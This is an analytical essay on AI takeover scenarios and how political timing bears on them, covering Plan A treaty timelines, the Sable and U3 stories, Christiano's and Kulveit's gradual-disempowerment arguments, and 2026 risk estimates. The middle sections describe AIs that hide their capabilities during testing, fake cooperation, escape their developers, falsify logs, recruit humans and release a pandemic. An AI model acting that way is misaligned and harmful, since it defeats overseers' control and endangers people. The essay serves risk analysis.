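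Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan but is not listed as an author, estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that preparing the monitoring technology would take one to two years. If work started only when the deal was made in early 2029, it would finish between early 2030 and early 2031, so a restart in 2030 is at the optimistic end. A 2030 restart looks more realistic if someone funds the technology before any president asks for it, and Alexander has recommended grants for that purpose.

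### Why a recommendation can assume political will but not speed

Alexander acknowledges that America is wise in this scenario "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably. This would be a serious flaw in a forecast, but it is reasonable in a recommendation, because the authors are trying to change the American government's choice and need to show what would happen if it chose well.

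A willing president would still have to find the chips, train the inspectors and wait for engineers to build the monitoring devices. If the plan left out those delays, it would recommend something no government could carry out and hide its most useful advice, which is to start the slow preparations early. Throughout the document, the AI Futures Project treats the decision to adopt Plan A as a recommendation and the effects that follow as predictions.

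Plan A also sets a limit in the other direction, because it predicts that any deal will eventually break down. Alexander cites nuclear agreements as precedents. START and its successor, New START, together lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended New START in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme barely lasted two years. Alexander also assumes that each side hides about 1.5% of its chips and works on dangerous AI in secret. The team calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That figure is uncertain, and *Additional research for Plan A*, the team's list of open questions, reports that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects.

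*Agreements Have a Clock* gives a test for any such deal: each country must be able to act in time when the other secretly advances. In terms of institutional delay, the condition is roughly:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time the cheat needs to win

With more than a decade to respond, even slow governments would probably act in time. They would have less time as AI improved, because a secret project would start closer to superintelligence. By 2034, Plan A has a way to deter cheating. The United States puts new data centres in Mongolia and China puts new ones in Canada, where the other country's army could easily reach them. If the deal collapsed, each country would move to seize the other's data centres, and the owner would destroy its own computers to prevent their capture. Somebody would still have to notice the cheating and order the seizure.

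### Eight days, five years, nine years and thirteen years

Some real arms control deals have taken weeks and others years. On 27 September 1991, five weeks after the failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range land-based nuclear weapons from abroad and remove tactical ones from its ships. Gorbachev announced matching steps eight days later. They could act quickly because both feared that the Soviet Union might lose control of its warheads, and they needed no treaty or vote. But they did not arrange any inspections, and decades later outsiders were still unsure how many such weapons Russia had kept.

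The partial ban on nuclear tests took effect nearly five years after talks began, but only about three months after the last round opened. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating in October 1958 and got stuck on inspections. In early 1963 the Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered three. The governments then left out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad, and their negotiators finished the treaty in Moscow between 15 and 25 July 1963. The US Senate approved it in September, and it took effect on 10 October.

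The START negotiators had to settle the hard part, inspections, because each side wanted to check the other's missiles on the ground. Talks began in June 1982, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty nine years later, in July 1991. It took effect in December 1994, more than twelve years after talks began. By then the Soviet Union had broken up, which meant its successor states had to approve the treaty too.

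Talks among many countries can take longer still. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, a November 2026 report in The Science Diplomat, describes a meeting in Geneva where governments agreed, after 13 years of discussion, to start developing rules for weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Experts now have two more years to write a text, so even if they finish on time, a draft will have taken 15 years. Governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The forum works by consensus, so a single country can delay an agreement.

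These cases make Veld's December treaty look less absurd than it does at first. Leaders who fear a nuclear war can make commitments within days, and a rule that is easy to check can be negotiated and approved by the Senate within a summer. But the 1963 treaty did not require anyone to switch off 90% of a valuable industry, and its negotiators had spent years learning one another's positions.

Plan A is harder because it requires governments to agree within months, in 2029, to inspections as intrusive as START's. Chips are in some ways easier to count than missiles, since few factories make them and the largest data centres are visible from space. The two governments can also begin with a pause and settle the permanent rules a year later. Getting most of the world to join within the same year seems much too quick, judging by the autonomous weapons talks, but Alexander thinks other countries'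 consent isn't strictly necessary because few of them could do much with AI on their own. Starting with two countries also avoids the consensus rule.

Maintaining the deal may be harder than signing it. Under Plan A, the deal must last eleven years, from 2029 to 2040, through presidential elections in 2032 and 2036. START lasted 15 years after it took effect. The Iran deal took about 20 months to negotiate after an interim agreement in November 2013, and a new US president abandoned it in May 2018, less than three years after it was signed. In Plan A, the share of people with jobs falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038, although the government pays every adult a large dividend. A candidate in 2036 could blame the deal for lost jobs or promise faster growth without it.

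### Would Washington accept the terms?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that AI 2040 mostly solves the wrong problem. The United States and China may well both fear uncontrolled AI, but they would still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits and who inspects sites with military uses, and counting chips more accurately can't settle those disagreements. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman argues that Washington would be most likely to reject those terms, while Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment.

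Alexander gives a good reason for China to accept a deal. He says it shares many of America's worries and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The case for the United States accepting one depends more on what its president believes. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect humans to keep control of superintelligences built in a race, whoever wins. A president who agreed would see very little to lose by accepting a tie, but one who expected to win and stay in control would see a great deal to lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium, describes the opposing view that China gains if only the United States stops. Critics of a unilateral halt have pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, which announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

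*AI 2040* includes a version of the failure Friedman expects. In an alternative called Plan C, the president spends a year talking to companies, China and other governments. China insists on checking American compliance itself, but the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres, so the talks fail. *AI 2040* therefore acknowledges that inspections could prevent a deal, as they nearly did with the test ban, and Plan A succeeds partly because its president lets the inspectors in.

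A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted an earlier step in Plan A, which needs political leaders to accept by about 2028 that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is inseparable from China policy. The reader wrote that most politicians see AI and China as separate subjects. The reader also expected candidates to compete over ever simpler promises, and thought that taking over the AI companies would beat a complicated treaty. *AI 2040* describes a single AI project under presidential control, but in Plan B, where the United States sabotages Chinese AI instead of making a deal. Another reader thought it too informal for the two presidents to settle limits on AI over the phone, since officials normally work out such details through fixed procedures.

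Some of the political conditions that Plan A needs had appeared by late 2026. In *Special Edition*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls AI the number-one issue of the 2028 election but admits that nobody knows what form it will take. The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* reports that Xi Jinping had expressed interest in a joint effort on AI governance. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that when the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump answered "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also cite a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, so a candidate who disagreed with Trump could appeal to many voters.

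Five of the plan's authors put the chance of a deal like Plan A at 3% to 15%, and the chance of a race at nearly full speed at 25% to 50%. Alexander argues that the plan is still worth publishing because real political change comes in a crisis, when governments adopt whichever plausible plan is ready. A finished plan could help governments decide faster, but counting chips would still take as long. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, describes the outline as close to what "fairly competent governments" would do.

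### A deal that may come too late

In Plan A, the deal comes about a year before AI would have automated coding. In reality, there may be less time. Hamamoto reports that Daniel Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that AI had about a 50% chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. In the version of *AI 2040* without a deal, AI reaches roughly that point in mid-2030 and becomes superintelligent in early 2031. If both happened 18 months earlier, superintelligence would arrive in the second half of 2029, while Plan A's inspectors were still counting chips. A pause agreed in the first weeks of the new presidency could still prevent this, but one agreed in the autumn might not.

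The authors have since become more interested in steps the US can take without other countries' consent. In August 2026 they suggested that it may be better to regulate American companies first and seek an international deal afterwards. One option is to temporarily stop improving the most capable models. Another is to let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. They argue that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer advanced algorithms to steal.

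This sequence resembles the one that worked in 1991, when Bush acted first and Gorbachev followed within eight days. But Bush could order his own armed forces to act, while some limits on private AI companies would probably need a new law. China would also have to choose to match those limits, even though a US pause would give it a chance to catch up.

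## Takeovers that need little political influence

Most of the scenarios so far require approval from someone in office. In two stories from 2025, an AI needs very little from presidents or parliaments because it wins through secrecy and force. One is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The other, by Joshua Clymer, was published online.

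### Sable: hired helpers, then an emergency

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a company called Galvanic that tests its newly trained AI, Sable, overnight on hard mathematical problems. During the night, Sable works out that it could achieve more without Galvanic's restrictions. The test lasts 16 hours. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes on a video version of the story, quotes the book comparing the test to fourteen thousand years of human thought. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem still unsolved when the book came out, but holds back to avoid attention. In the morning, Galvanic's engineers see a few solved problems and are pleased.

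Sable then copies itself out of the company and runs on computers that nobody monitors. SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives enough durations to roughly date most of what follows.

| Time since the overnight test | What happens | What Sable needs from people |
|---|---|---|
| A few days | Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers | Ordinary use of the product |
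| No date | Galvanic releases a smaller version, Sable-mini, to the public | Ordinary use of the product |
| The next two months | Sable earns and steals money and recruits people | Helpers, lobbyists, researchers who take bribes |
| About 5 months | It sabotages rival AI companies | Quarrels and scandals among their staff |
| 5 to 6 months | A pandemic begins | Confusion about the cause |
| About 1 year | A tenth of humanity has died | Dependence on its medical help |
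| About 2 years | Factories start to make humanoid robots | A shrinking workforce |
| 3 years | Sable becomes superintelligent | Nothing |

Sable mostly recruits helpers, hardly any of whom hold office. It befriends lonely people, takes remote jobs under false identities and has a human front man keep advanced robots in a barn. Its main contact with politics is through lobbyists. Intelligence agencies notice its cyberattacks but blame human hackers. In terms of the four stages of influence, Sable gets access to millions of people within months and becomes a trusted adviser to many of them, but it does not need to steer a cabinet.

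A small version of this labour market already exists. On Rentahuman.ai, AI agents can pay people for physical tasks, and one agent offered $100 to anyone who would hold up a sign in public. The Decoder calls the site "probably just a gimmick", but it suggests that hiring people would be among the easier parts of Sable's plan.

Governments stop mattering when the pandemic starts, about half a year after the test. They respond with everything they have, but this strengthens Sable. Soon every AI chip in the world is running Sable-mini, which takes about an hour to design a treatment for one patient. Researchers halve that time within a week. A president who suspected Sable could not switch it off without letting patients die. So many workers have died that nobody resists automation any more.

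Even the Sable story includes a large transfer of power by consent. In *AI 2027*, officials let AI make their decisions because its advice is good and they fear China. In the Sable story, a disaster gives people a more urgent reason, and they hand over hospitals and factories without much debate.

### U3: trouble inside one company

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) is a story set over roughly two years from early 2025. An AI company uses repeated self-improvement to train U3, a model far more powerful than its existing ones. U3 automates the company's research. Some people worry about U3's goals and about reasoning that nobody can follow, but the company largely ignores them because commercial and international competition is so intense. U3 has developed goals of its own and only pretends to cooperate. Once it is superintelligent, it secretly takes control of the company's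 computer systems.

At this point U3 most needs the trust of its developers, which it gets by doing their work well. It doesn't have to argue for less oversight, because everybody has already decided to keep going in response to the race between companies and countries. A government that wanted to intervene after U3 had taken over the company's systems would depend on logs and test results that U3 could falsify. U3's position resembles that of the power-hungry chief executive in Kastner's scenario, who also wins inside the company before anyone outside has a reason to investigate.

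Clymer's two years end in early 2027, so the full story is running late. The sequence could still be right with later dates.

### How slow institutions can help an attacker

Suppose a legislature needs eight months to pass an emergency law. An AI that needs the law, perhaps to build robot factories without planning permission, has to wait. But if the government needs the law, perhaps to shut down suspicious data centres, nobody can lawfully stop the AI during those eight months.

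An AI that plans to use force therefore benefits from every delay in the government's response. Sable needs about half a year between the test and the pandemic. The White House in *AI 2027* takes just as long to understand what is happening, even though the company shows officials what it has built. Officials facing Sable would first have to discover that anything was happening at all.

A disaster might not make governments act any faster. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), an essay on whether an alarming event would lead governments to restrain AI, gives three reasons to doubt that a pandemic would. A severe one could keep society so busy with the sick that the chance to regulate AI passes, while the leading AI companies carry on at nearly full speed. People might also never learn that AI was involved, since scientists still disagree about the origins of COVID-19 and even the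 1918 flu. And because AI would probably help with the medical response, the disaster could make people want more of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Experts had warned for years before COVID that careless laboratories might start a pandemic. Then millions of people died, and the riskiest virus research continued almost everywhere, even though nobody could rule out a laboratory accident. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a superintelligence to give any warning. An earlier accident would involve a much weaker AI, and companies could respond that the solution is a smarter AI.

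They mention one case in which a shock led to drastic action. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to do so. This supports the idea that a crisis helps whoever has a plan ready. It gives less support to the idea that a crisis brings change quickly, since the invasion began 18 months after the attacks. By that point in the Sable story, more than a tenth of humanity is dead and the robot factories are about to open.

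Slowness can also protect people when it keeps AI out of places where it could do harm. Sable sabotages its commercial rivals but can't reach some military AI laboratories, because their networks aren't connected to the outside world. A hospital or laboratory that took ten years to adopt AI would give Sable fewer openings than one that took ten weeks. A society is most at risk if it adopts AI quickly but responds to trouble slowly, which could easily happen in a wealthy democracy with businesses keen to use AI and a divided legislature.

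### Laboratories, mines and robots take time as well

Sable avoids most of the political delay but faces a physical one. It can't kill everyone at once, because people run the power stations and chip factories it depends on. Yudkowsky and Soares give it three years to end this dependence, and whether that is long enough depends on how soon machines could maintain themselves.

In their *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI systems could keep growing their own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years. He puts the chance of it becoming possible within 20 years below 10%, and the chance that it never does at 10% or 20%.

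Lee cites the slow spread of robots that already work. Delivery robots that looked ready to spread everywhere had not done so six years later, though no major breakthrough seemed necessary. Waymo's driverless cars drive well but will take years to replace most taxis. Chip factories also rely on a great deal of knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if all their employees disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge because it is valuable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

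Cotra believes manufacturers now make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled output every year, they would be making 100 million a year after about 13 years. Reaching that rate in a little over three years, close to Sable's schedule, would require doubling output every three months. The robots would also need to be much better than today's, which aren't very useful.

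An AI could manage with fewer robots if people did the remaining work. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces follow its instructions, perhaps a decade or more before robots can do everything. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people because, for example, someone has to be at a mine in Chile when a machine there breaks down. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands would be enough. If so, a small number of people working for the AI, willingly or under threat, could make a takeover possible.

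If Lee is right about the number, an AI can't avoid politics. It would have to keep tens of millions of people fed, working and obedient, which is roughly the job of a medium-sized state. Lee doesn't think people would put up with this, and hopes they wouldn't. Sable's workers obey because they need its medicine to stay alive. That could plausibly work for a while, but it would also give millions of people a strong motive to look for another source.

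Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments would slow an AI down. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they give the example of a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only two and a half times faster. They argue that a clever AI could also spend less time on experiments, the equivalent of the hour in the shop, by learning more from existing data, running many tests in parallel, or building a device that works whichever of its theories is true.

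All of this seems plausible, but their main historical example is weaker than they suggest. The Human Genome Project finished in 13 years instead of 15, and scientists did most of the mapping in the last two years using better methods. But they first needed eleven years to reach that stage. An AI might shorten those eleven years a great deal, but the example doesn't show that it could shorten them to months.

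The end of the Sable story depends on a much larger jump, in which a superintelligent Sable needs only about a week to invent molecular factories that can copy themselves, perhaps as often as once an hour. If that is possible, the shortage of robots hardly matters. Cotra doesn't think anyone can give this route a very low probability. Lee suspects that it might need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. There is little evidence either way because nobody has built anything comparable. Whether readers find this last step plausible probably determines how they see the whole story.

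### Can the ending be certain if the route isn't?

The most useful criticism of the Sable story comes from Kraus (2025), who points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that each obstacle Sable overcomes is also a chance to stop it. Galvanic could have paid attention when its AI began to think in a language its monitoring tools couldn't interpret. Better security might have prevented the escape, and stricter laboratories the pandemic. By then there could also be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might help people resist.

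In *Why did you pick this setup?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody can predict the exact route, and that any detailed story will include parts that look implausible. They claim to know the ending because almost all routes lead to it. Similarly, someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing.

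Both sides are making a claim about how many ways there are past each obstacle. If an AI faces *n* obstacles, has *k* independent ways past each one, and each way works with probability *p*, then:

chance of getting past them all = (1 − (1 − p)^k)^n

If an AI has to get past five obstacles, and each way past an obstacle has a 50% chance of working, it succeeds about 3% of the time with one way past each obstacle, 51% with three and 85% with five. Kraus's objection is therefore strong only if Sable has to follow the route in the book and can't keep trying others.

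But the attempts aren't really independent, because a failed one may alert people, who can then block the others. How many attempts an AI gets depends partly on how fast institutions react. The AI might try several more times if investigators need a year to understand one failed break-in, but it may get only one attempt if they can find the cause and warn every company within a week. The chess comparison leaves this out, since a human playing Stockfish can't call for help or shut the program down during the game.

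Kraus also finds it seriously implausible that nobody would suspect AI while a plague goes on for years. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* treats it as practically certain that the next cyberattack on critical infrastructure will involve AI, so the intelligence agencies in the story would surely consider AI involvement. They might still assume that people were using AI as a tool, and fail to notice that the AI was directing them.

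When asked on their website whether the world would be better prepared for a later start, Yudkowsky and Soares answer, "We can hope so". They also say, in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, that they deliberately wrote an especially slow version. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have skipped the helpers, the lobbyists and the pandemic, which would leave almost no political timing to argue about.

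### When slow politics protects people

Slow politics rules out a takeover only if the takeover requires political influence. Tegmark's Omegas need voters, so fixed election dates slow them down. Agent-5 in *AI 2027* needs officials to waive planning rules for its robot factories, so a reader who thinks this would take ten years has good reason to doubt the 2030 ending. That belief alone is no reason to doubt the Sable story or Bostrom's scenario in which the AI prepares in secret and then strikes.

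An AI blocked by one route might also try another. Agent-5 waits for officials to trust it because it loses little by waiting. If winning their trust took 20 years and a rival AI was likely to appear in two, it might prefer to risk using force. In that case, slow institutions would have reduced the chance of a peaceful takeover but made a violent one more likely.

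## Scenarios in which humans lose political control slowly

In another group of scenarios, AI gains political influence so gradually that laws can pass at their normal speed and elections can take place on time. Officials and companies hand over work a little at a time, usually for good reasons, until people can no longer take it back. Slow government is not an objection to these scenarios, because they already assume it. The two best-known versions are a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, who also proposed the economic definition of slow takeoff, and a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment".

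### Institutions that chase what they can measure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error works poorly for helping Bob decide whether Alice would make his country better, because no quick result shows whether you have succeeded. Machine learning improves a system by trial and error against a score, so it improves our ability to achieve easily measured goals more than our ability to achieve other goals.

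Governments have many goals that are hard to measure, and they usually pursue them through numbers. In Christiano's scenario, police forces use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safe. At first this means better policing, but eventually it means hiding failures and pressing people not to complain. Lawmakers similarly end up with laws that only seem to solve voters' problems. For a while, people notice these distortions and correct them with better measures or bans. Later the systems become too complex for people to correct unaided, so they use AI for that too, and that AI also needs a measurable target.

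AI can come to steer decisions without any AI trying to. By then many people sense that something has gone wrong, but their campaigns for reform are poorly targeted. Experts disagree in good faith, partly because people really are getting richer. Some countries slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily.

### Influence-seeking systems and the sudden failure

The second half of Christiano's essay adds AI systems that seek influence. Training favors systems that score well, and a system that wants influence for its own purposes will score well because that gets it deployed. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default. Tests may not catch them, because if people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest, these systems have a reason to seem honest.

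In these scenarios, AI systems gain access and trust by being useful and making sensible policy recommendations, much as a good consultant does. Occasionally one fails badly; an automated company might take people's money and disappear, for example. Most people understand the danger in general terms, but reducing it is expensive, and they may not act without a clear warning. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into doing more.

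In Christiano's scenario, AI gains control once society can no longer recover from a correlated failure, in which many automated systems fail together. Until then, AI systems cooperate because people can replace any that misbehave. After that point, they have more to gain from the chaos of such a failure than from cooperating. Christiano expects the trigger to be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems stop working as intended, which deepens the crisis and pushes other systems into conditions their training didn't cover. He also describes a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens. They try to respond, but their response has to go through the same systems.

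The essay gives almost no durations. Christiano says he is scared "even if we have several years", and that in a fast enough takeoff the same problems would occur inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world.

### Why states listen to their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections, but even more because states can't function without people.

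| What the state needs | How this gives citizens influence | How AI weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Productive citizens bring in more revenue, so the state invests in them and gives them a say | AI generates most of the income that the state taxes |
| Labour | Officials use their own judgement and can refuse to cooperate | AI does the administration and helps to write and interpret the laws |
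| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders or let a government fall | Autonomous weapons and surveillance need far fewer people |
| Consent | Most people obey the law without force, and can protest or revolt | AI predicts unrest and lets the state stop it early |

All states depend on people to function, and even a totalitarian state has to staff its secret police. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments needed educated citizens and the rule of law. Both became democracies after about two generations.

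Davidson and colleagues make a similar point about coups, since a plotter with AI workers would not need to recruit people. In the slow scenarios, humans lose control without anyone plotting to take it. For example, a finance ministry buys software because it is cheaper, and an army buys drones because its neighbour has them.

The closest existing case is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its people. Such a state can buy the loyalty of its elites and army, and its citizens take less part in politics. Norway is an exception, with a great deal of oil revenue and a very healthy democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil and still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army. AI could eventually replace everything in the table, whereas oil replaces only taxes.

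### A worked example: revenue without workers

Suppose a country gets 80 of every 100 units of revenue from taxes on workers and 20 from taxes on company profits. As AI spreads, revenue from profits grows by 30% a year, and revenue from workers shrinks by 5% a year. The numbers are invented, but they show how the process could look from inside. After *n* years:

workers' share of revenue = (80 × 0.95^n) / (80 × 0.95^n + 20 × 1.3^n)

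The last column below shows the share of a year's revenue the government would lose in workers' taxes if a quarter of all workers went on strike for three months.

| Year | Total revenue | Workers' share | Cost of the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80% | 5% |
| 5 | 136 | 45% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 324 | 15% | 0.9% |
| 15 | 1,061 | 3% | 0.2% |

The real loss of leverage would be steeper, because a strike in year 0 would also stop companies from making profits, while by year 15 a strike would hardly affect most of them.

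The government in this example becomes ten times richer and can easily afford to pay everyone a generous income. This solves the economic problem, but by year 15 the citizens depend on the government for money, whereas in year 0 it depended on them. They can still vote, but the government would risk very little revenue by postponing an election. Voters would have three or four elections over those 15 years, and would probably be better off at each one than at the last.

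*AI 2040*'s recommended Plan A leads to a similar position, in which most people live on a government dividend instead of wages.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between economy, culture and state transmit damage as well as help repair it, so a healthy government might not be able to fix a damaged economy, and public opinion might not restrain the government. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to influence both laws and attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI would have the same motive and more money, and every restriction they defeated would make them richer.

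Workers have received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does the work, people lose their main source of income and with it most of their influence over what companies produce. The loss of cultural influence is harder to measure. People get more of their news, advice and companionship from AI, and ideas can spread without people to pass them on. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep such an ideology alive.

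Attempts to repair one system can weaken another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they depend on it more, as in the worked example. If it protects citizens from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they can read and hear. Giving voters more direct power over the state makes it more vulnerable to whatever influences them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people no longer decide anything important but may live very comfortably, so this outcome could easily be mistaken for success. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food, land or energy because AI systems outbid them.

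### What sets the pace

Kulveit and colleagues offer no timetable, but their argument suggests that how fast AI gains influence depends more on competition than on trust. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 has to win over particular officials, who could in principle refuse. In a gradual scenario, a general who distrusts AI may still buy it because the enemy has done so, and a company that insists on human managers may go bankrupt.

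However, some institutions face more competition than others. A firm can lose its customers within a year, while a tax office has no competitors and a court has very few. The economy would therefore probably change first and most ministries later. The loss of human control becomes irreversible only when governments no longer depend on people in any important way. The last such dependence may well be on the armed forces, since soldiers who can refuse orders are a check even on a government that no longer needs taxpayers. An arms race or a war could end that dependence early. Otherwise, measured rates of government adoption are a better guide to the pace than AI's test scores.

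Regaining human control would also take time. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to stop investing in human skills before AI can fully replace them, because people won't want to train for jobs that are about to disappear. A country that decided to reverse course after ten years would need experienced tax inspectors, judges and officers, but it might have trained hardly any.

The paper quotes one estimate with dates. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. A "gradual" loss of control could therefore take as little as ten years, less time than the first START treaty took to go from opening talks to taking effect.

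### Why nobody could name the date

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, describes gradual loss of control as a process with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. This makes the loss hard to date even in hindsight. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite its strong starting position. One could reasonably date that loss to 1832, when Parliament widened the vote; to 1846, when it voted to end the tariffs that protected landowners' grain; or to 1911, when it took away the House of Lords' veto over most laws.

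In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes the point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome in practice, from a visible takeover, when AIs are clearly in charge. In *AI 2027* the two are at most a few years apart. In a gradual scenario they could be decades apart, and people might argue throughout about whether they had already passed the point of no return.

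On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano suggested one way to recognise the point of no return. He imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then, people would have no alternative workforce, the AIs could stop anyone who tried to go back, and almost everyone who does anything in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose going back. This description doesn't specify how many AI employees it would take to reach that point, and 100 million might not be enough.

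Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track warning signs, such as AI's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how complex legislation has become. Governments could use these to judge the direction and speed of change, but not how much time remains, because nobody knows where the tipping points are. The paper lists finding them as an open research question.

### Could people change course?

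The simplest objection is that voters and officials would notice and reverse course. Kulveit and colleagues answer that voters and officials might not notice in time, that the companies would fight a reversal, and that a country that reversed course alone would fall behind the others.

Democracies sometimes give up a useful technology. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany decided within months to close all its nuclear power stations, and it closed the last three in April 2023. This shows a rich country can accept an economic cost for something its voters want. But the closure took 12 years, although nuclear power had supplied less than a quarter of the country's electricity, and it followed a highly visible disaster. If AI reached the armed forces in ten years, a reversal at that speed would come too late unless it began almost immediately.

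The argument about rival countries is the strongest of the three replies, but it supports acting together rather than showing that action is impossible. Kulveit and colleagues partly accept this and recommend international coordination, human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the more people will try to get around it.

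*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption is open to doubt because mass unemployment, a financial crash or a war over chip factories could halt AI development long before people lost their influence, even if voters did not understand what was happening to them.

Another objection is that AI advisers could help. An adviser that reliably does what its user wants could warn a voter that a dull procurement bill matters, or help a legislator understand a law that no human could read. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning individual AI systems is not enough. Society can still drift away from what people want when a company's AI faithfully raises profits and a ministry's AI faithfully cuts costs. But they also recommend AI "delegates" to represent people's interests, so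 they evidently think good advisers would be useful.

Honest AI advisers would probably help people notice the problem much sooner, and they might speed up negotiations between countries. But they wouldn't end the competition, since a general's adviser will help the general keep up with the enemy. The objection therefore makes Kulveit's scenario less plausible but doesn't refute it. It is weaker against the second half of Christiano's essay, where some advisers are dishonest and nobody can tell which.

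### Christiano's view in November 2026

Seven years after his essay, Christiano expects events to move much faster. From 9 to 11 November 2026, he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the sentence Christiano considered most important, in which he said there was "a high risk" of an AI takeover in the coming three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals make the decisions on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

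He gave further figures in an interview published a week later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a broader figure, which also counts people whose normal lives end because of collateral damage.

| Event | Within | Assumption | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 3 years | Development as fast as possible | About 50% |
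| AI takeover | 1 year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| AI takeover | 1 year | Full speed, without precautions that slow it much | Significantly more than 10% |
| Superintelligence | 1 year | No slowdown | Maybe one in three |
| Misaligned AI ends normal life for the listener | 1 year | None stated | Maybe 20% |

These estimates are reasonably consistent. If the risk were the same every year, a 50% chance over three years would mean about 21% a year, though Christiano says much of the risk comes after the first year. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, and he told Patel he was speaking as a private citizen.

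His main short-term worry is that AI companies are automating their own research, which he says rapidly increases the quality and quantity of research labour (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He also pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, and to METR's findings (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

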